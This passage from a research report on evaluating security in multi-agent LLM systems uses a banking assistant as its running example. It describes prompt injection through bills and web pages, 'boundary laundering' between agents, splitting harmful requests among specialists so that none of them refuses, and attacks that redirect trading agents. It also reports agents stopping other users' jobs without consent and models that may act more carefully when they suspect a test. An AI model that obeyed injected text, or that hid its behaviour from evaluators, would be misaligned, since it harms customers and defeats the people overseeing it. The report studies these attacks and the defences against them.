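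$$\frac{3(0.3) + 2(0.6) + 1(0.9)}{6} = 0.5,$$

compared with a plain average of 0.6. It is lower because attacks in this example weaken as they travel. The index is useful for comparing how far harm spreads, but it still uses only the final outcome of each run. It cannot show which agent passed the harmful text on and which one blocked it.

That requires a record of what happened during the run. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 examined full traces (complete records of the run) and 20 examined the messages or actions of individual agents. The other four looked only at how an episode ended or at the final output. Even a full trace shows only the order of events. It may show that the planner read a bill and that the executor later paid a stranger, without showing that the bill caused the payment. Among the 20 works with full traces, only one, Agent-BOM, included an explicit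 graph of which events depended on which.

An assessor can test whether the suspicious text caused the wrong payment by replaying the run without it and changing nothing else. The agents may behave differently each time, so this requires several runs with the text and several without. If the agents make the wrong payment only when the text is present, the text probably caused it. The assessor can then remove the text at a later point, such as from the planner's message, to find out which agent passed it on.

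Of the 44 works, 42 kept the membership of the system fixed, and ten used deception games or negotiations. Published success rates therefore also provide little evidence about what happens when an unknown agent joins a working system, gains the others' trust or loses its access.

### How much a number of runs can show

Each percentage in He and colleagues' table probably comes from 140 runs, because PEAR's banking environment pairs 14 customer tasks with 10 attacks for each goal and every percentage corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 140. Three of the twelve success rates are zero.

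Zero successes in 140 runs does not mean that the attack never works. If each run has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{140}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that would be reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{140} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/140} \approx 2.1\%.$$

A true success rate of about 2% is therefore still possible. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember. Establishing that a rate is extremely low takes many runs. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, a bank would need about 3,000 runs with no successes.

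Even 2% may be optimistic, because the 140 runs reuse the same 14 tasks. If all ten attacks on a task always had the same result, the experiment would contain only 14 independent observations, and a true rate of 19% would be possible. Real results will usually be equivalent to between 14 and 140 independent observations. These estimates don't cover attacks that nobody tried, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows.

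A 2% success rate is also worse than it sounds if the attacker can try repeatedly. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

A biller who sends one customer a malicious bill every month would need more than four years to make 50 attempts, but one with 50 customers at the same bank could make them all in one month.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt in every situation had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 attempts would be almost certain. The actual rate was lower, presumably because the attacks nearly always failed in some situations and often succeeded in others.

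An average attack success rate of 2% can describe different risks. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success on every customer's task, at least one of 50 independent attempts on a task will succeed about 64% of the time. If the chance is 20% on one-tenth of tasks and zero on the rest, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts on a randomly chosen task will produce a success only about 10% of the time. To find out which case applies, an assessor should repeat each attack on the same task as well as trying many tasks. An attacker who learns from failures might do better than either calculation suggests.

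### Wrong verdicts and useless systems

Testers need a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. A program can reliably check whether money reached an account, but for vaguer goals testers often use another language model as a judge. Kavathekar and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human labels on 140 records from TAMAS. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which falls when the judge raises false alarms or misses real successes. The score averaged 89%, but was only 75% for attacks in which agents deliberately contradicted one another. A small difference in success rates between two designs on that type of attack could easily come from the judge's errors.

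False alarms matter most when successes are rare. Suppose that an attack really succeeds in 1% of runs, and that the judge catches 90% of those successes but also wrongly flags 5% of the failures. It will report a rate of

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 5.9\%,$$

and more than four-fifths of the reported successes will be wrong. When the rate is low, the assessor should read every run that the judge has flagged, along with a sample of those it has not.

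Programs can also misclassify results. PEAR's attacks on computing resources count as successful if the run times out or reaches a limit on retries. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against every GPT pair. Dong and colleagues point out that larger models tend to reason for longer and so reach the time limit more easily. A slow agent's run might therefore count as a successful attack even if the attack had little effect. They left these attacks out of their injection tests because injections make runs longer anyway. A fairer check would compare the time and cost of the same task with and without the attack.

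Even when the judge scores a test correctly, the result may not reflect real use, because a model that suspects it is being tested may act more carefully than it would with real customers.

Finally, a low attack success rate can reflect a system's poor performance rather than its security. In ACIArena's medical tasks, attempts to redirect CAMEL had a success rate of 0% with GPT-4o-mini, but CAMEL answered only 7% of the medical questions correctly when it wasn't under attack. An and colleagues think CAMEL was often unable to carry out the injected instructions, rather than resisting them. They saw a similar problem with AGrail, a defence in which an agent checks the others. On MetaGPT's coding tasks, AGrail reduced the success rate of attempts to redirect the system from 79% to 12%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 58% to 7%.

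An assessor should measure utility both with and without an attack, and make sure the measure reflects what users need. TAMAS measures utility by the share of required tools that the agents call, so a payment assistant could score 100% even if it paid the wrong amount.

Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety and utility into one score with a harmonic mean, which penalises a system that does badly on either:

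$$ERS = \frac{2 \times \text{safety} \times \text{utility}}{\text{safety} + \text{utility}}.$$

This is convenient for ranking designs, but a system with 60 for both safety and utility gets the same combined score as one with 45 for safety and 90 for utility. A bank would probably not consider the two equally good, so it should look at the separate scores before choosing.

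## Comparing a multi-agent design with a single agent and with other designs

If a test shows that the planner and executor obey instructions in a malicious bill, the bank has found a weakness in its assistant. To find out whether a single agent or a different arrangement of several agents would have done better, it needs a matched comparison, which changes one feature of the system and keeps the rest the same.

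### How a matched comparison works

Suppose the bank builds a second version of the assistant in which a single agent has all the tools. The bank keeps the model, the customers' requests, the malicious bills and the scoring the same, and runs each version 200 times. These invented results show what the bank might learn.

| Attacks that succeed with one agent | With planner and executor | What the second agent did |
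|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | Left the failure unchanged |
| 30% | 60% | Made it worse |
| 0% | 30% | Created it |
| 30% | 10% | Reduced it |

The first three rows correspond to what Yang and colleagues call inherited, amplified and composition-induced effects. They have no label for the last row, though they say that interaction can reduce risk. "Unchanged" is approximate, because with 200 runs each, the 95% margin of error on the difference in the first row is about nine percentage points.

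Some failures, such as a loss of independence between voters, can't occur with a single agent. To test for them, the assessor keeps the group and varies how the agents are related, perhaps by comparing five voters that share a model with five that use different models.

Keeping everything else the same is hard, because splitting an agent in two also changes its instructions, what each agent can see, which tools each one has and how much computing the system uses. If all of these change at once, the bank learns which version is safer but not why. It should also compare how many ordinary tasks each version completes.

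Researchers often don't compare a multi-agent system with a single agent or with other multi-agent designs. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 studied failures that could also happen to a single agent, and only six of those tested one. An overlapping group of 36 studied failures with no single-agent version, and 12 of those varied the relationship between agents that was being studied. Most of the evaluations (39 of the 44) compared at least two conditions, but these were often something else, such as the system with and without a defence.

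### Thirteen designs and a malicious user

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It tests a single agent and 12 multi-agent designs, generally changing one feature at a time. The attacker is a user who asks for something harmful, like the second attacker in the bank's threat model. The tasks are adapted from three single-agent benchmarks and include 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

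The designs varied in roles, topology and memory. An orchestrator could hand a whole plan to one executor, give it one action at a time, or divide the work among two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. Four specialists could work in one of three topologies, a star around an orchestrator, a chain or a mesh. Memory meant how much of the earlier reasoning and actions each agent could see.

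The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task when each agent had private memory. The last column shows how many of 42 ordinary browser tasks it completed.

| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop | Ordinary browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 92.9% |
| One executor, broad plan | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 83.3% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% | 92.9% |
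| One executor, one action at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% | 92.9% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% | 97.6% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 97.6% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% | 95.2% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 81.0% |

With two specialists, GPT-4o completed 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 10% as a single agent. The two-specialist design also completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only usefulness would have preferred the more dangerous design.

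The riskiest topology was the star for browser tasks and the chain for code and desktop tasks. The chain for code passed work from a designer to a programmer, a reviewer and then a tester. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this familiar order made harmful requests look like ordinary specifications. The paper's headline figure is the 3.8-fold increase in the browser, but the increase was 4.5-fold for the code chain, which completed almost as many ordinary programming tasks as the single agent (56% against 58%).

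This is a better test of topology than the message-tampering study by He, Lin and colleagues, but its designs are not perfectly matched either. The star has an orchestrator and four specialists, while the chain and mesh have only the specialists.

The desktop results are the least informative. They cover only 44 tasks, so 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the ordinary desktop tasks in any design, so it may have been unable to cause some of the harm.

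Memory made less difference than roles or topology. In the browser, sharing the full history among all agents changed harmful completions from 31% to 33% in the star and from 7% to 8% in the mesh. For code, it raised them from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and lowered them from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. But in the browser mesh, shared memory raised the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%. On the browser tasks, the mesh with shared memory did about as little harm as the single agent and was at least as useful.

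### Newer models and unfinished harm

Hagag and colleagues also ran some of the tests on five other models. Two open models followed GPT-4o's pattern. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's harmful browser completions rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% on browser tasks in every design, and at or below 1.2% on code. Its rates were higher on desktop tasks, at 11.4% for one agent and 15.9% when an orchestrator handed a plan to one executor, a difference of only two tasks.

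These figures suggest that the choice of design matters much less with a well-trained model, but they count only completed tasks. Hagag and colleagues also recorded runs in which the system took at least one harmful action without finishing the task. When both are counted, GPT-5.4 did something harmful in 3% of browser tasks when it worked alone and in 28% when an orchestrator gave a detailed plan to one executor.

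For GPT-4o, the same design had the opposite effect, reducing harmful browser runs from 24% to 7%. An assessor choosing a design therefore can't assume that its results with an older model will hold for a newer one.

### When several agents were safer than one

On browser tasks, three GPT-4o team designs completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent (10%): an orchestrator that handed a plan to one executor (5%), an orchestrator that gave one executor a single action at a time (3%), and the mesh (7%). With 100 tasks, the difference between 7% and 10% could easily be chance, and even the difference between 3% and 10% is borderline. After correcting their scoring, the researchers spot-checked some of the logs and found disagreements in 7% of those they checked. They corrected these too, but some errors probably remain in the unchecked logs.

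The evidence for the first design is stronger if harmful actions count even when the task isn't completed. Working alone, GPT-4o did something harmful in 24% of browser tasks, compared with 6% when it wrote a broad plan for one executor. In that design, it refused 94% of the requests at the planning stage, compared with 75% when it worked alone. Hagag and colleagues suggest that concentrating the reasoning in a planning step made the model more careful. On desktop tasks, none of the GPT-4o teams with private memory did something harmful more often than the single agent, although several completed more harmful tasks.

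The advantage disappeared on coding tasks, where the broad-plan design did something harmful in 35% of tasks, compared with 13% for a single agent. So separating planning from execution, as the banking assistant does, can help or hurt, and nobody has run this comparison on banking tasks.

### Does dividing a task hide the harm?

Hagag and colleagues attribute the danger of specialists to each one seeing only part of the task. In the star, a specialist starts with only the orchestrator's latest instruction in its context. In one example, a user asked for an email that impersonated a supplier to obtain confidential details. The single agent refused, but in the team, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the fields of the email and another to click "send". Neither specialist had seen the whole request, and both complied.

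That accounts for the specialists, but not for the orchestrator, which saw the whole request. It refused only 40% to 45% of the browser tasks at the planning stage when it had specialists to direct. When it directed a single executor one step at a time, it refused 82%, so giving orders in small steps can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps having a team of narrow specialists makes the model focus on assigning work rather than judging it, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

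The memory results are also some evidence against the explanation that specialists complied because they saw too little. If that were the reason, showing them everyone's actions and reasoning should have made them refuse more often, but in the browser star it made almost no difference. The mesh results fit the explanation better, since agents in the mesh could see the goal and refused 78% of browser requests while planning. However, the mesh for code was still about twice as risky as a single agent. A direct test would give each specialist the user's original words and change nothing else.

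The study covers only harmful requests from users, so its rates are weak evidence about attacks in which a biller hides instructions in a file. It also leaves out monitors and approval steps, which a real deployment might have.

### The same web tasks for one agent and for seven

The attacker in Malla and Siby's study is closer to the biller. Besides the delegation loop described earlier, Malla and Siby tried to get agents to enter a saved password on a fake login page and to upload data from the user's login session to an outsider. They gave the same tasks, browser and overall set of tools to a single agent and to a team of seven: a dispatcher, a credential manager and five specialists. Each agent had the same budget, so the team could use more computing in total.

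The table combines three conditions: normal instructions, stricter security instructions and a mode in which agents reason before acting. Each percentage comes from 36 trials.

| Model | Password, one agent | Password, team | Session, one agent | Session, team | Loop, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% | 69% |
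| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% | 50% |

These results include every outcome that a matched comparison can reveal. The password attack on the two Claude models looks inherited from the single agent, since it almost always worked against both one agent and the team. With GPT-5.4, the team was much more vulnerable than the single agent, especially under normal instructions, where the attack succeeded in 11 of 12 trials against the team and none of 12 against one agent. The team also introduced a new failure, the loop.

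The loop result needs a small qualification because Malla and Siby counted a success when the agent framework, CrewAI, crashed after one agent's request to another went unanswered, which can't happen with a single agent. A single agent might still get stuck in some other way, so an assessor who cares about availability should count how often each design fails to finish the task, whatever the reason.

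GPT-5.2's team was safer than its single agent against the session attack, but apparently by accident. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams that the researchers classified, an agent wrongly concluded that the system lacked a necessary tool, which another agent had. The same mistake would stop legitimate work. A bank that saw the attack succeed 47% of the time would be wrong to credit the team's caution, and the attack might succeed more often once somebody fixed the mistake.

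The stricter instructions, which told agents to distrust directives in web content and to protect credentials, had mixed effects. Against the password attack, they lowered the success rate from 100% to 75% for the GPT-5.2 team and from 92% to 58% for the GPT-5.4 team, but barely helped the Claude models. Against the session attack, they lowered the success rate to zero for single agents on three of the four models, but for only one of the four teams. With these instructions, single agents often avoided the malicious content altogether, while teams reached it about as often as before. Developers may therefore need to retest a defence that works on a single agent when they split that agent into several.

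Each condition has only 12 trials, so a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 22%. All the trials of an attack repeat the same scenario, so they show how consistently a model behaves in that scenario, but not how it would behave on other websites. The only topology tested was a mesh in which the specialists could delegate to one another.

### Which role, and which link

Comparisons within one design can show where it is most exposed. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked four roles in a simulated trading firm. Analysts read news and social media, researchers debate, a trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. The study ran the system on GPT-4.1 with five assets over 61 trading days in early 2026. It counted how often an attack changed the final decision to the one the attacker wanted, excluding days when the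 system would have made that decision anyway.

| Role attacked | Attack | Push to sell | Push to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst | Instructions in posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | A persuasive dishonest debater | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Replaced objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A false order to suspend risk controls | 95.5% | 98.9% |

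Na and colleagues warn against ranking risk managers as the weakest agents. Each role faced a different attack. The attacks on analysts required only publishing something online, while the others required access to an agent's prompt. The risk manager also has the last word, so nobody can correct it. A matched comparison would give each role the same false instruction in turn. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* (ICLR 2026) paired the same roles with the same kinds of attack on six technology stocks and found every role vulnerable, but its results can't be used to rank the roles either.

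The trading study also compared four topologies and found none that was robust in general. Majority voting helped under some conditions. With three analysts, one compromised vote can decide the result only if the two honest analysts disagree. Changing a decision often did little financial damage. The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of the decisions it could have changed, but when it succeeded, the median effect on a $100,000 portfolio was zero dollars. A bank that compared designs by success rate alone could therefore choose the one that loses more money.

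Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, compare the links between agents. Corrupting a few of them did most of the damage: on average, the most critical 20% of links accounted for more than half of all successful attacks. Their method, also called MESA, tries to find those links before anyone attacks the system. It starts with the map of connections, looking for example at whether messages could take another route. Then it runs ordinary tasks with each link removed, and again with the link in place but its messages replaced by uninformative filler. For a link $e$ in a system $G$, the second test measures

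$$\Delta_{mask}(e) = acc(G) - acc(G^{mask(e)}),$$

the drop in accuracy when the link carries no information. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 60% when the reviewer's messages to the coordinator are blank, that link scores 30 points. MESA turns each measure into a rank and combines the ranks by a fixed rule.

In customer-service tasks, monitoring the top 10% of links covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random. When Li and colleagues added a detector to a fifth of the links, they prevented 32.2% of attacks using the links MESA selected and 14.0% using random ones. But accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3% with MESA's links and 97.4% with random ones, presumably because false alarms do more damage on important links.

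MESA ranks links by its estimate of how much corrupting each one would matter. It doesn't estimate whether an attacker can reach a link, so an assessor has to combine the ranking with the threat model. MESA's attacks are designed to make the system give a wrong answer or take an unauthorised action. A link that carries a customer's private details but rarely affects the answer could therefore rank low, even though a leak there would be serious. All five models in the tests were open-weight. A ranking adds little for the banking pair, which has only two links, but it could save a lot of work in a system with fifty links.

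### Teams that fail without an attacker

Two studies from late 2026 compared a single agent with several agents when nobody was attacking. Their results don't strictly measure security, but they help explain why a team of agents might ignore a danger that a single agent would deal with.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write software for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Within that budget, the software could treat at most 14 of every 100 patients, and 28 had sepsis. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

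One agent wrote the software alone, while the team had a manager who divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's gap on one task therefore poorly predicted its gap on the other.

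Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because somebody else could act. Team members were less likely to test the finished software or to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. The researchers estimated the safety gap across all the models, then estimated it again after accounting for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The gap fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for

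$$\frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of it. This is suggestive but doesn't prove the cause. A Claude model labelled the behaviours after learning how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. This brought the teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the news task. The researchers also tested a single agent with extra safety instructions, which helped them tell whether a team improved because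 of its structure or only because it had been reminded about safety.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined 77 scenarios in which several users shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. Either one coordinator served everyone, or each user had their own agent. The coordinator usually did better. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30% for separate agents that could talk to one another. In group bookings, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

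Agents often communicated too late or to no effect. In the group bookings, the agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. In the clinic, four of the five models did at least as well when their agents could not message one another, perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes. With a computing budget and 16 users, most agents never acted.

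GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores. But if the operator had promised that no user could stop another's work, the higher-scoring runs would also have been the ones with security failures.

Separate agents sometimes beat the coordinator once they had better instructions or a leader. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. This shows that instructions can matter more than the number of agents. But the comparison is no longer matched, because the coordinator did not get those instructions and might have improved with them too.

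Paliskara and colleagues scored the main outcomes mechanically, but they used AI to help write the scenarios and did not check the AI judgements about consent against human judgements. Their comparison is most useful to an operator who could choose either design. A bank whose assistant deals with a retailer's agent doesn't have that choice, because neither company is likely to let the other's agent act for both.

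## Fixing, retesting and deciding whether to deploy

Testing will probably reveal weaknesses in whichever design the bank chooses. For each one, the bank can add a defence, remove the permission that makes the weakness dangerous, require a person's approval, or hold back the release. Defences need testing too, because they may stop one version of an attack but not another, or stop legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones.

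### Five questions about a defence

Suppose the tests show that a false account number in a bill can reach the payment tool. The bank's engineers add a payee check, an ordinary program between the executor and that tool. It compares the account number in each new payment with the customer's saved payees and refuses the payment if there is no match. Yang and colleagues propose five questions for judging any defence.

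| Question | Answer for the payee check |
|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | From a bill, through the plan, to a new payment |
| What can it observe? | The account number and the saved payees, but not the bill or the plan |
| When does it act? | Before the money moves |
| What must the bank trust? | The list of payees, the program, and the rule that every new payment goes through it |
| What can the bank recover if it fails? | Nothing through the check itself; the bank would have to reverse the payment |

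The check works even if both agents obey the attacker, so it is more dependable than telling the executor to be careful. Stricter instructions had mixed effects on the agent teams that Malla and Siby tested.

Yang and colleagues also sort defences into four kinds by what they control. The banking examples here are illustrations.

| Kind of control | Example at the bank | What it may leave behind |
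|---|---|---|
| Identity, policy and authority | The payee check | Effects of a permission that an agent has already used |
| Trust and the structure of interaction | The planner accepts only a fixed form from the executor, not free text | False entries already in memory |
| Detection and containment | A monitor pauses the session if the plan changes after an agent reads a bill | Anything outside the monitor's view |
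| State, provenance and information flow | Every account number carries a label that shows its source | Information that an agent has reworded or passed on through an unmonitored channel |

### How the attack can remain possible

Blocking one path does not protect the customer if another path causes the same loss or breaks a different promise. The payee check leaves at least four other paths to consider.

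| Remaining route | Why the check misses it | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes the account number on a scheduled payment | The check covers only new payments | The same check on scheduled payments |
| The assistant pays the biller twice | The biller is a saved payee | A limit of one payment per request |
| A correct payment carries the customer's balance in its reference line | The check reads only the account number | A fixed format for the reference |
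| The assistant first adds the attacker to the saved payees | The check relies on that list | A list that only the customer can edit, outside the assistant |

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) measured how well some of these routes work in AgentDojo's simulated bank. To imitate an agent under an attacker's full control, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. With no defence, 75% of attacks through new payments succeeded, as did 87.5% of attacks that changed a scheduled payment.

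If $p_r$ is the success rate of route $r$, an attacker who can choose a route will presumably take the best one, so the bank's exposure is

$$\max_r p_r.$$

Blocking only new payments would leave this maximum at 87.5%. The bank would have fixed a weakness, but a well-informed attacker would be just as likely to succeed.

### Limiting what each agent may do

Muruaga's own defence, the Agentic Principal Chain, checks permissions outside the language models. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives only the permissions that both the first agent and its own role allow:

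$$S_{executor} = S_{planner} \cap S_{role}.$$

This rule is awkward to apply to the banking pair. If the planner had no right to make payments, the executor would have none either, so the bank would have to formally give the planner that right but no payment tool.

The system also keeps a list of forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. An agent may have permission for each action separately but not for both in one session.

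| Measure | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through new payments | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks that change a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Attacks that change the password | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Customers' tasks completed, with no approver | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Customers' tasks completed, with a simulated approver | 68.8% | 58.8% |

The attack rates come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the completion rates from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the table does not describe a single system. The remaining 12.5% is only two runs out of 16. In both, the customer's task called for the same type of action as the attack, so the defence could not distinguish one from the other.

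That problem is larger for the biller's attack than the table suggests. The defence controls types of action and deliberately leaves detailed checks of their values to other tools. Muruaga's test added an extra call to the customer's task, but a biller could instead change the account number in the payment the customer requested. The type of action would be correct but the money would go to the wrong account, so the bank would still need the payee check.

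The list of forbidden combinations must also be complete. On a different benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. The list applies only within one session, so the defence would not connect a bill the assistant read in March with a payment in April.

Finally, little of this evidence covers teams of agents. The AgentDojo tests used a single agent. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all produced the expected outcome. This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that a team of agents can still do useful work under them.

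*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, a defence that restricts routes between agents more directly. SEAgent records how information passes between agents during a task and checks the route against a set of rules. One rule stops an unverified agent from reaching any tool above low sensitivity, either directly or by asking another agent. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time without SEAgent and never with it.

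A bank should be cautious about that zero result. Another SEAgent rule forbids unfiltered outside material from leading to a sensitive action, which is what happens when an agent pays a bill. The rule might block legitimate bills or miss malicious ones, depending on how the bank labelled its file tool. The researchers measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so the banking result does not show how many legitimate payments would go through. Their evidence on attacks between agents is a case study, and they switched the rules off when they measured how useful a multi-agent system remained.

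### Tracking where information came from

CaMeL, a defence for single agents, divides the work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The second reads untrusted material but has no tools. Malicious instructions in a bill therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that protecting every agent in this way does not protect the team. They asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because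 untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover two channels, one for instructions and one for values that came from tools. The program that runs the plan rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. At the bank, the instruction might be to pay a given amount to a given account. The amount and account number would travel separately, and the model that writes the executor's plan would not see them.

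The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and made 949 attack attempts for each model and defence. "Separate" in the table means each agent had CaMeL but the messages between agents had no extra protection.

| Model | Attacks: none | Attacks: separate | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: none | Tasks: separate | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
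| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the measured benefit came from protecting each agent separately. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks out of 4,745 than that did, and it lowered task completion by a further 1 to 15.5 percentage points. With GPT-5.5, the full defence lowered task completion by more than 20 percentage points without preventing any attacks, because none in the benchmark worked on that model even without the defence.

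The case for multi-CaMeL therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. The benchmark's attacks weren't written to exploit the gap between agents, but the job applicant experiment shows that someone could write one that does. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of general resistance, since better attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large competitions. A bank that expects determined attackers might reasonably accept the drawbacks of multi-CaMeL for its stronger guarantee, but a company whose agents summarise public reports probably shouldn't.

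Fable 5's low completion rates may be misleading. It refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from setting the plan before seeing the data. In a separate test on industrial maintenance, agents that couldn't find the requested data sometimes returned data for a different period, and later steps in the plan used it. A banking assistant could make a similar mistake by paying February's bill when March's was missing.

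Multi-CaMeL would not solve the bank's original problem on its own either. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any rules about values. A malicious bill could not add a second payment, but the planned payment might still use the bill's false account number. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports this kind of failure in the original CaMeL, where the plan to grant access stayed the same but the wrong person received access because of a false identity number. Multi-CaMeL can carry a record of each value's source to the payment tool, so the bank could add a rule that account numbers must come from the saved payees.

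The guarantee also covers only teams in which each agent takes orders from one parent, not teams whose agents share memory or message one another freely. The current software can miss some indirect dependencies between values, so it may sometimes fail to enforce the separation.

### Counting honest payments too

A defence that refused every payment would stop every fraudulent one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, therefore test each defence on pairs: a forbidden use of some information and a permitted use that the task requires. Let $D$ be 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead, and $A$ be 1 if the permitted use does. The score for each pair is

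$$C = (1 - D)A.$$

The defence scores 1 on a pair only if it gets both halves right. Refusing everything gives $D = 0$ and $A = 0$, so it scores 0. In one experiment, a filter that checked only for sensitive types of content blocked most forbidden disclosures but never got both halves of a pair right.

In another of their experiments, several agents each supplied part of a protected record, and a further agent put the parts together. Checking each part separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, because no part looked like the whole record, while checking all the parts together allowed none. Both checks allowed the same 459 of 480 permitted uses, so checking the parts together did not reduce usefulness any further.

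The researchers built these fragments deliberately, so the 413 does not show how often such leaks happen. When models produced the material themselves, it formed the forbidden record in only three of 60 cases. The wider check also has to recognise the record. When the researchers split it among as many as 15 agents, the check missed it in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was present, and the system let the action proceed. Blocking unrecognised actions would be safer, but it would also stop some permitted ones.

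For the bank, each test of a defence could pair a payment to a saved payee with an almost identical payment to a stranger. This would show whether a low attack success rate came from the assistant judging payees well or from it rarely paying anyone.

### Containment and recovery

Recovery repairs what an attack changed before containment stopped it from going further. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and stored state in agents, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes.

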